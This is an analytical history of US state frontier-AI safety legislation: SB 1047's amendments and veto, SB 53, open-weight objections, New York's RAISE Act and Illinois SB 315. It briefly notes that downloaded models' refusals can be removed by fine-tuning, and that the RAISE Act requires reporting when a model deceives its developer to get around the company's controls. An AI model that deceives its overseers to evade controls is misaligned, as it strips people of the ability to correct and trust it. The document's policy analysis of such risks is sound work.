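The shutdown duty would have applied only to training and to copies that the developer controlled, so open-weight models downloaded by others would not have needed a kill switch. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify any customer buying enough of it to train a covered model and be able to shut down that customer's work.

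Suppose a company spent $150 million on computing power to train a model, and a criminal used the model to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to show that the company had broken one of its duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, and that this had caused the damage. The court could have considered how the company's protocol compared with those of similar developers and how faithfully the company had followed it. The penalty could have reached 10% of the computing cost, or $15 million, for a first violation and 30% for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages. People who lost power could not have sued under the bill, but they would have kept their rights under existing law.

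### The August 2024 amendments

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23 that it did not support SB 1047 as written but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. It mainly objected to letting a state agency set safety standards and sue companies before any harm had occurred. The company argued that AI safety was too new for that and that the state could easily be wrong about what worked. It wanted developers to design and publish their own safety plans, and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

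Wiener announced amendments on August 15. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, attributes them to talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he had a reason to present the amendments as modest. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
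|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over three of its tasks |
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Penalties required harm or imminent danger, but the attorney general could seek a court order without either |
| Judge a company's care partly by its safety plan | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Drop a rule requiring uniform public prices | Adopted |
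| Set a threshold of at least $10 million for fine-tuning | Adopted at $10 million |
| Drop checks on cloud customers | Checks kept |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Kept at 72 hours |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the safety plan | Broader protection kept, with simpler rules for contractors |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Category kept |

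Others besides Anthropic also asked for changes. Calvin credits start-ups and larger companies with the removal of the pricing rule, and the fine-tuning threshold was meant to reassure open-source developers. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout, so a developer would only have had to act as a sensible company would in its position, rather than provide assurance that its model was safe.

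Some changes made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, not just send them to the state, and auditors had to follow binding rules. The deadline for the first audits moved from 2028 in the June version to 2026.

The fine-tuning amendment seems to contain a drafting mistake. Developers were responsible for modified copies of their models, but the final definition included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded cheaper fine-tuning, which can also be dangerous. The June committee analysis had cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 training examples are enough to start changing a model's behavior.

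### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and the heading of its August 21 letter to Wiener ends with the word "OPPOSE" (OpenAI, 2024). *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) lists the company as a supporter, perhaps because the letter praises the bill's aim of developing frontier AI safely. Chun and colleagues also write that the amendments removed the checks on cloud customers, but the final text still includes them.

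OpenAI argued that weapons risks are a national security matter for federal agencies, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply is mostly fair, because although OpenAI's letter mentions the safety protocols and the state agencies that would enforce them, it objects to a state regulating AI safety and not to how the bill would do so.

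Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters expressing concern, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, ThePrint reported. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the National Venture Capital Association opposed the bill too. In its letter, the association warned of "severe unintended consequences" for innovation and California's economy (NVCA, 2024).

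TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all registered opposition in June. The California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association did too, although their members were unlikely to train an AI model costing $100 million. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, which groups like these probably joined out of solidarity or a general dislike of new liability.

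The California Chamber of Commerce identified a real flaw in SB 1047. The version before the committee let a developer claim an exemption for a model without dangerous capabilities, but only before training it, when nobody could test it. The committee responded by removing the exemption, which the California Chamber probably did not want. The California Chamber also objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its high-risk uses. The Chamber of Progress argued that the June text favored the largest existing developers by treating models built on theirs more leniently than new ones.

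Some of the industry's most useful allies against the bill were Democrats in Congress. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued that reliable tests for catastrophic risk did not yet exist and that the bill neglected proven harms such as discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also said it required companies to adhere to guidance that had not been written, but the bill only required them to consider such guidance. Her fear that kill switches would scare entrepreneurs away had some basis for services that a developer runs itself, but a developer can already cut off customers who use its model through those services.

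Eight California members of the House wrote to Newsom on August 15. After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged "great improvements" and supported the whistleblower rules and the plan for a public computing cluster, but they still wanted the legislature to reject the bill. Business groups used these objections in their own letters. OpenAI's letter quoted Lofgren and cited Nancy Pelosi, whom a Democratic governor could not dismiss as easily as a trade association. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna in its letter to Newsom.

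Supporters were just as varied. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The service employees' union SEIU California registered its support, and Chun and colleagues also list actors and their unions as supporters. Two of the most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it did not require a license.

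Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, cautiously supported the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic came close to supporting it. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It also blamed much of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it said had recognized too late how much unnecessary burdens mattered. Another leading AI company, based in the same city and also a member of the trade association TechNet, sent a letter the same day that reached a different conclusion.

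### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28, 2024, by 48 to 16, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI* gives 41 to 9. The counts probably differ because members can add their votes after the first count. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day, by 30 to 9 according to the encyclopedia article, or 29 to 9 according to that day's announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

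The number of senators opposed rose from one to nine even though the amendments had mostly weakened the bill. The Assembly vote also fell short of the 54 needed to override a veto. Newsom therefore risked less by vetoing SB 1047 than he had with the truck bills.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. This could give the public "a false sense of security".
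- It ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even basic functions.
- It lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading and might not keep up with the technology.

The bill's text supports Newsom's first reason. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but it could not have lowered the $100 million minimum to cover a cheaper model that was dangerous. This is a good reason to broaden the law, but not to leave the largest models unregulated.

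Newsom's second reason is accurate but does not fit the harms in question. A company whose model mostly wrote marketing emails would have needed a safety protocol, but the same model might help someone with an ordinary chatbot at home design a weapon. A business that only used a covered model for basic functions would have had no duties as a developer. Newsom's approach is a reasonable way to regulate AI in hiring or lending, and his objection closely resembles the California Chamber's.

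His third reason conflicts with parts of the bill. Developers would have had to test each model and review their protocols every year, and the agency would have updated the thresholds each year in light of the scientific literature. Newsom praised the US AI Safety Institute's work on guidance, which the bill already required developers to consider. He was right that there was little evidence yet on which safeguards worked, but waiting is also risky. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that delay could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities advance suddenly.

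Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as OpenAI and other companies wanted, but he did not adopt OpenAI's main argument, that the state should leave the subject to Washington. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and he disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in national security risks from AI.

### The expert report and SB 53

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that a group of researchers would help develop new safeguards. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had been a vocal opponent of the bill and that her AI start-up had raised $230 million.

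Li's group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. The report took no position on particular bills, but it recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outside experts check those claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of incidents. It advised against relying on computing power alone to decide which companies to regulate, though it accepted such thresholds as a useful first filter. It also found that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft.

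Wiener had already introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July 2025 he added duties based on the report. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, and it took effect in January 2026. The table compares it with the final version of SB 1047.

| Duty | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Same computing threshold, no cost threshold; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
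| Safety plan | Published protocol designed to meet a duty of reasonable care | Published framework, with contents largely up to the company, which must follow it |
| Before release | Test the model and add safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model, including risk assessments if the developer is large |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but large developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators |
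| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who assess critical risks | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations, if there is harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
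| Liability for catastrophes | Attorney general could seek damages | No new liability |
| Cloud companies | Must identify large customers | No duties |

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 undermines his first stated reason for vetoing SB 1047. The law still covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it adds a revenue test that makes the main duties apply to fewer companies. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would escape most of these duties, however dangerous its model. SB 53 also applies regardless of whether anyone uses a model in a high-risk setting. Its lighter duties explain Newsom's change of mind better than the range of companies it covers.

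Much of SB 53 follows what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. Companies decide what goes into their plans, the state focuses on whether they publish those plans and describe them truthfully, the usual deadline for reporting incidents is 15 days, and cloud companies have no duty to check their customers. The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic's proposal shaped the bill, because the expert report also favored disclosure and a senator whose bill has been vetoed has good reason to return with a milder one.

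However, SB 53 left out the central part of Anthropic's proposal, which would have made developers share liability for a catastrophe if a poor safety plan had contributed to it. Anthropic warned in August 2024 that transparency alone might let a company declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Under SB 53, a company can still comply by committing to weak practices and following them.

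SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. If a large developer promised to run a particular test and skipped it, the attorney general can seek a penalty even if nothing went wrong. Under SB 1047, unless there was harm or imminent danger, the attorney general could have sought a court order but not a penalty. However, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, so companies may worry more about the embarrassment.

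Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, an AI safety group, sponsored SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, shortly before the final votes. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress remained opposed. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they followed the European Union's code of practice or had a safety agreement with the federal government, but it did not ask for a veto. Andreessen Horowitz objected to a state regulating how companies develop models.

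The remaining opponents of SB 53 had less to object to. Shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill, legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. The bill mostly required companies that already published safety frameworks to keep doing so. New York's amended RAISE Act later took a similar approach.

### Independent verification and the 2026 order

Outside audits returned in 2026, when Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. The bills create a system of state-recognized AI auditing, including independent verification organizations, private bodies that check AI companies' work. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) calls California the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

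The two laws restore part of SB 1047, which California dropped in 2024. That bill would have had a state agency write rules for auditors, and the new system also gives the state a say in who checks AI companies. But SB 1047 would also have required every covered developer to hire an auditor each year. WilmerHale expects outside checks to become "an increasingly important component" of companies' compliance programs, which sounds more like a growing expectation than an annual requirement for frontier developers, and the companies that most need an audit are the least likely to choose one.

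The legislature did require audits in another AI bill, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parents, sue the company. SB 1047 would have given victims of a catastrophe no similar right to sue. Legislators could more easily picture chatbots harming children, and Lofgren had argued in 2024 that they should start with harms that were already happening.

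On September 18, 2026, two years after vetoing the tougher SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026). The order gives agencies some of the role that companies had objected to in that bill. But agencies can use only the powers the legislature has given them, so the order cannot by itself make developers liable for catastrophes, fine them for releasing an unreasonably risky model or require them to be able to shut a model down. Newsom's successor could also withdraw it.

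## The open-source argument against SB 1047

Meta, venture capitalists, academics and non-profit groups shared an objection to SB 1047 over open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify these models, which campaigners usually call open source. Meta's Llama models were the leading examples in 2024. Many start-ups relied on open-weight models because they could not afford to train their own.

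The full argument has four steps, though few opponents set out all of them:

1. Developers cannot control what other people do to copies of their models.
2. They cannot shut down copies that they do not hold.
3. If the law made them responsible for such copies, they would stop publishing weights.
4. Start-ups and academics would suffer most, because they depend on published weights.

Opponents often criticized different versions of the bill. The table compares three versions: the April 2024 text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*; the summer wording, as described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the European Audiovisual Observatory; and the final text in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

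| Issue | April 2024 | Summer 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that made a model "covered" | More than 10²⁶ operations, or enough to expect similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Same as in summer |
| Fine-tuning that created a new covered model | No separate threshold | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million |
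| Reach of the shutdown duty | All copies held by "a person" | Covered models, plus derivatives the developer controlled | Only models and derivatives the developer controlled |

### Control over modified copies

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which build or host open software and models, compared an AI model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note and could not control its users without invading their privacy. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, objected that developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Fei-Fei Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill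 will harm*, wrote that no developer could predict every use of a model.

The bill's open-source critics were right that developers can't control what others do with a model they have downloaded. Meta trains its models to refuse to help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but other people can easily remove those refusals by fine-tuning a downloaded copy, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained in July 2024.

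Under the April text, developers in that position needed a safety protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" against hazardous capabilities, including those that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The final text required reasonable care, and a harm counted only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. Calvin gave the example of an attacker who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, in which case the original developer would not be responsible. The ransom note comparison does not fit the final bill well, because a criminal can write a ransom note by hand and it does not cause mass casualties.

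Andreessen Horowitz (2024) went further and told Wiener that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. This is wrong under the final text, which limits "developers" to people who train a covered model or fine-tune one above the threshold. The definition the firm cited determines which copies the original developer must consider.

### The shutdown duty

Li warned that a "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else might delete. Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version, the shutdown requirement did not apply to open models outside the original developer's control. Wiener had said much the same. But Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the summer text applied this limit only to derivatives, not to covered models themselves.

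The firm had found a flaw in the wording. The final text corrected it by adding "controlled by a developer" to covered models as well, so Meta would not have needed a way to shut down a copy of its model on a student's laptop.

A start-up that feared losing access to a model would have had a reason to prefer open weights, because a downloaded copy keeps working, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off its customers.

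### A $1 million and a $12 million modification

Suppose a start-up had spent $1 million fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, the most powerful open-weight model when Meta released it in July 2024. Meta trained the model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold for a covered model, so neither Meta nor the start-up would have had any duties under the final bill.

The start-up would still have no duties under the bill if it modified a later Meta model that did cross both training thresholds. Understanding AI estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $100 million, so $1 million would buy about 10²⁴, a thirtieth of the fine-tuning threshold. Meta would have had to publish a safety protocol, test for the risks of later modifications before release, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The drafting mistake that left cheaply fine-tuned copies out of the definition of derivatives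 might have spared Meta responsibility for the start-up's copy, but Meta would still have had to test for such modifications.

A firm that spends $12 million modifying the same model passes the $10 million test, but at those prices it buys only about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill also required 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the firm would not be a developer either. Meta would have had to take reasonable care over the firm's copy, because the definition of derivatives did include copies in that range. If computing became cheap enough for $12 million to buy 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the firm would become the developer of a new covered model, with its own protocol, tests, annual audits and shutdown duty.

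The $10 million floor would therefore have changed nothing at 2024 prices, when 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $30 million, but it would have started to matter once that much computing cost less than $10 million. From 2027 an agency could have lowered the operations threshold enough to cover the firm that spent $12 million, but the floor would have exempted the start-up that spent $1 million at any threshold.

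### Start-ups and universities

More than 130 start-up founders and the start-up investor Y Combinator said in a letter that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz argued that even early-stage AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training. It pointed out that several had raised that much from investors, but a company can divide $100 million between its staff and several models without spending that much on any one training run.

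The firm also warned that at least three existing models already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Their operation counts were for original training, but the threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered.

Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the $100 million threshold, but said that more public investment could push them over it. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face expected start-ups and academics to pass the computing threshold soon. Both outcomes were possible, and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face noted in Fortune (2024) that public or philanthropic organizations might train large models too. But no agency could have lowered the $100 million minimum, so as computing became cheaper, increasingly powerful models would have fallen outside the bill. Understanding AI said this might make the law ineffective.

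Most start-ups and universities therefore had little to fear from the bill's duties. They would have suffered mainly if large developers had stopped publishing model weights.

### Whether companies would have withheld weights

The *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, published by the R Street Institute, predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Representative Lofgren's letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, cited Meta's recent decision not to release an advanced model in Europe. That decision shows companies will withhold models because of regulation, but Europe's rules differed from the bill's. Wiener replied that SB 1047 did not ban open-sourcing, and supporters wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could publish any covered model after appropriate safety tests.

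Nobody can know whether SB 1047 would have discouraged companies from open-sourcing their AI models, because the bill never took effect. Companies also have other reasons to stop releasing models openly. In July 2025, with no such law in force in California, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

The final amendments still left open-weight developers with one serious problem. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and add safeguards later. Once a company has published the weights, it can do none of this for the copies other people hold. Both companies would have had to take reasonable care, but the open-weight developer would have had to take nearly all of its precautions before release, and a court might have judged them after a catastrophe. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed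 in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, said that compliance would still be a significant burden for such companies.

Understanding AI compared the problem to a law that made truck manufacturers certify that nobody would turn their trucks into bombs. Such a law might end truck sales. A future model might likewise help someone carry out a cyberattack that does $500 million in damage, but also help defenders prevent many others. The final bill listed four factors for judging reasonable care, all about the developer's safety work and none about the model's benefits. The bill did not stop a court from considering those benefits, but company lawyers would probably have advised against relying on that.

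Supporters answered that developers already face this risk. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that existing law requires everyone to take reasonable care and makes negligent people pay for the foreseeable harm they cause. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that contracts with users often limit such claims. That limit applies to purely financial losses, and a hospital that loses power in a cyberattack has no contract with the developer.

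Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Understanding AI that companies should not release any model the bill would stop them from releasing. This argument is persuasive for a model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon, since nobody can recall published weights, but less so for a model that helps both attackers and defenders of computer networks. Bengio (2024) expected the bill to encourage safety research, which would have eased the conflict between the bill and open release if it had produced safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

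The European Union's AI Act doesn't exempt the largest open models either. Chun and colleagues explain that it frees open-source developers from some duties, but not if their models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train or pose a systemic risk for other reasons. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded that threshold but not California's.

### What the argument achieved

Opponents used the argument to improve the bill's wording. Wiener cited the fine-tuning threshold and the limits on models "controlled by the developer" as responses to the open-source community, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). The final bill also reserved one of nine seats on its oversight board for a member of that community. But the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, said in its statement on a possible veto that its concerns from May remained, including the burden on open-source development and start-ups'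 access to advanced models.

The argument had less visible influence on the veto. None of the three main reasons in Newsom's message concerned open weights. His complaint that the bill ignored smaller models even conflicted with the argument, since a law that covered them would reach more open-weight developers. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had campaigned against the bill, nevertheless celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. The argument may have contributed to the veto by giving academics and Democrats in Congress a reason to oppose the bill that did not depend on the interests of large companies, but that is hard to prove.

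SB 53 leaves out the provisions that open-source advocates disliked most, including the shutdown requirement. Large companies must still disclose their safety practices, whether or not they publish their models' weights.

The AI Alliance (2025) repeated the argument in a June 2025 letter to New York's legislative leaders about the RAISE Act. In a summary of the letter, it objected to "placing liability on developers for downstream uses they cannot control". The governor later negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53, and these changes should have removed much of the basis for that complaint.

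### Competition with China

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener in August 2024 that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with American ones and that California might drive developers abroad. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, which changes the fourth step of the argument. If American companies stop publishing weights, start-ups can still download a capable model, but it will probably come from China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House took a similar view, calling for leading American open models and saying they had geostrategic value.

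Chinese models weaken the safety case for restricting American ones, because an attacker who cannot get an American model can use a Chinese one. They would also have reduced American developers' risk of liability under SB 1047, since a court might have found that an American release had not materially enabled an attack if the attacker could have done the same damage with a Chinese model.

But SB 1047 never became law and SB 53 does not restrict publishing model weights, so neither explains why Chinese developers took the lead. Opponents of a future state law would need to show that its particular duties would stop American companies from publishing weights.

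### Start-ups and small businesses

Opponents of privacy laws make a similar argument about small businesses. In both fields, large companies benefit when legislators hear from smaller, better-liked organizations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made both arguments in its letter to Newsom, writing that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI and that SB 1047 could hinder the use of open-source models.

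The smaller organizations usually have their own interests at stake. In Maine, retailers and Meta both opposed a limit on data collection because the retailers bought targeted advertising and Meta sold it. Start-ups that built on Llama also had a reason to support Meta on liability for published weights. So did Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers.

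Start-ups had less in common with OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell access to closed models that compete with open ones. Annual audits of the closed models would not have directly cost a start-up using Llama anything. Legislators could have met most of the start-ups' objection by exempting developers of open-weight models from liability for modified copies, but OpenAI would still have opposed the bill.

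## New York's RAISE Act and the election campaign over its author

In June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which contained some of the same duties. The vote was 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Its authors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Democrat who had worked as a computer engineer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after the two lawmakers agreed to replace the whole text with one based on California's SB 53.

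The version that legislators passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used SB 1047's thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in computing costs. A company that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models had to

- write a safety protocol with reasonable protections and publish it, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details;
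- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and add appropriate safeguards;
- hold back any model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon or from a model acting on its own;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill was already milder than SB 1047 because it didn't require developers to be able to shut down their models, hire outside auditors or check cloud customers. Only the attorney general could enforce it. It also partly addressed the AI Alliance's complaint about liability for downstream uses. A developer was responsible for harm inflicted by someone else only if it had contributed substantially to the harm, could have foreseen the misuse and could reasonably have prevented it.

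### Six months of lobbying the governor

Bores sent drafts to the leading AI companies before he introduced the bill. He told Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that some gave "very substantive engagement", while venture capital groups in California declined to suggest changes and later spent money to defeat the bill. The disclosed spending is consistent with his account. The American Innovators Network, a start-up lobby group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, ran the most visible campaign against the bill.

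Transformer found that in 2025 the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in the state. One contract included recruiting local people to "champion responsible AI". The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. Some Facebook ads offered readers a form letter to send to the governor.

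NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the bill. Bloomberg Government reported that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills of this kind. A group of technology companies and universities spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements in the final weeks, according to Feedbagel's *New York's AI Safety Bill Weakened*. Anthropic registered to lobby in the state for the first time in July 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025)).

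These are small sums for New York. Clients spent a record $384.8 million lobbying state and city governments there in 2025, according to City & State's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year* (2026), and casino developers were among the biggest spenders. The American Innovators Network's contracts came to less than 0.1 percent of the total.

Both sides also raised money for Hochul's re-election. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, the city's technology association, held fundraisers for her, according to Dayen in The American Prospect. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

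On December 9, Hochul sent the sponsors proposed changes that replaced the entire bill with the text of California's SB 53, almost word for word. Tech:NYC had wanted the act to look more like California's law. After Hochul signed the act, Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

The similarity between the association's request and Hochul's proposal suggests influence, but the proposal went further than the request. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites sources who said Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. Hochul also had her own reasons to choose a text that another large Democratic state had just adopted, especially with President Trump about to issue an order against state AI laws. Her spokesperson said that donations have no effect on her decisions.

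### What the amendments changed

Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill. She signed it on December 19 in return for a chapter amendment, which Bores and Gounardes introduced in January. Legislators could have let the original, stricter act take effect by not enacting the amendment by March 19, 2026, although Hochul would presumably have been less willing to bargain with them again.

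The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repealed and replaced the original text. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | As amended | Compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Release of risky models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Same |
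| Safety plan | Must contain reasonable protections | Must describe "in detail" how the company handles risks | Slightly stricter |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Shorter (SB 53 usually allows 15 days) |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Same at first, higher for repeat violations |
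| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division receive the protocols | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules | Broader powers |

As in SB 53, the revenue test leaves out developers that have little revenue. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the company of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist.

The amendment also removed a clause on knowledge distillation, the use of a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that this "let China off the hook", because the clause was meant to cover companies such as DeepSeek. But the original text might not have covered them either. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if training it cost more than $5 million, but the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total.

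A more important change narrows the definition of an incident. Under the June text, a company would have had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours if the theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet used the weights to hurt anyone. Under the amendment, a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The 72-hour deadline, which the sponsors presented as one of their main gains, therefore applies to far fewer events.

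The RAISE Act kept one kind of early warning. A company must report when a model deceives it to get around the company's controls, if the behavior occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country" (*Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). The San Francisco Public Press called the New York and California laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. The newspaper's description is more accurate for the duties that companies face from the first day, and New York's amended text lacks the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53.

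Gounardes's claim rests on the new office. Large developers must file a statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. They must also name their main owners and pay the office's costs. The office can also consider further reporting requirements, so it might require companies to report stolen model weights sooner without a new vote in the legislature. Its effect depends largely on who runs it and how fully they are willing to use its powers.

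### The same framework in Illinois

In his State of the State address in January 2026, Governor Newsom of California called SB 53 "a template for the nation" and boasted that New York had adopted the same approach. Hochul had brought California's text to New York, and Tech:NYC had welcomed it.

Illinois legislators drew on the California and New York laws for their own bill, SB 315, and added an independent auditor to check whether a developer follows its own safety policies. The bill passed almost unanimously and was on Governor JB Pritzker's desk by mid-June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Its sponsor, Democratic Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the Trump administration's threats against such laws, saying Illinois was "pretty independent".

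California had dropped a similar audit requirement from SB 53 shortly before passing it. A common text can therefore weaken one state's bill and still give the next state a basis for stricter rules, much as Connecticut's privacy compromise later did. Bores made this argument when he said the RAISE Act had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

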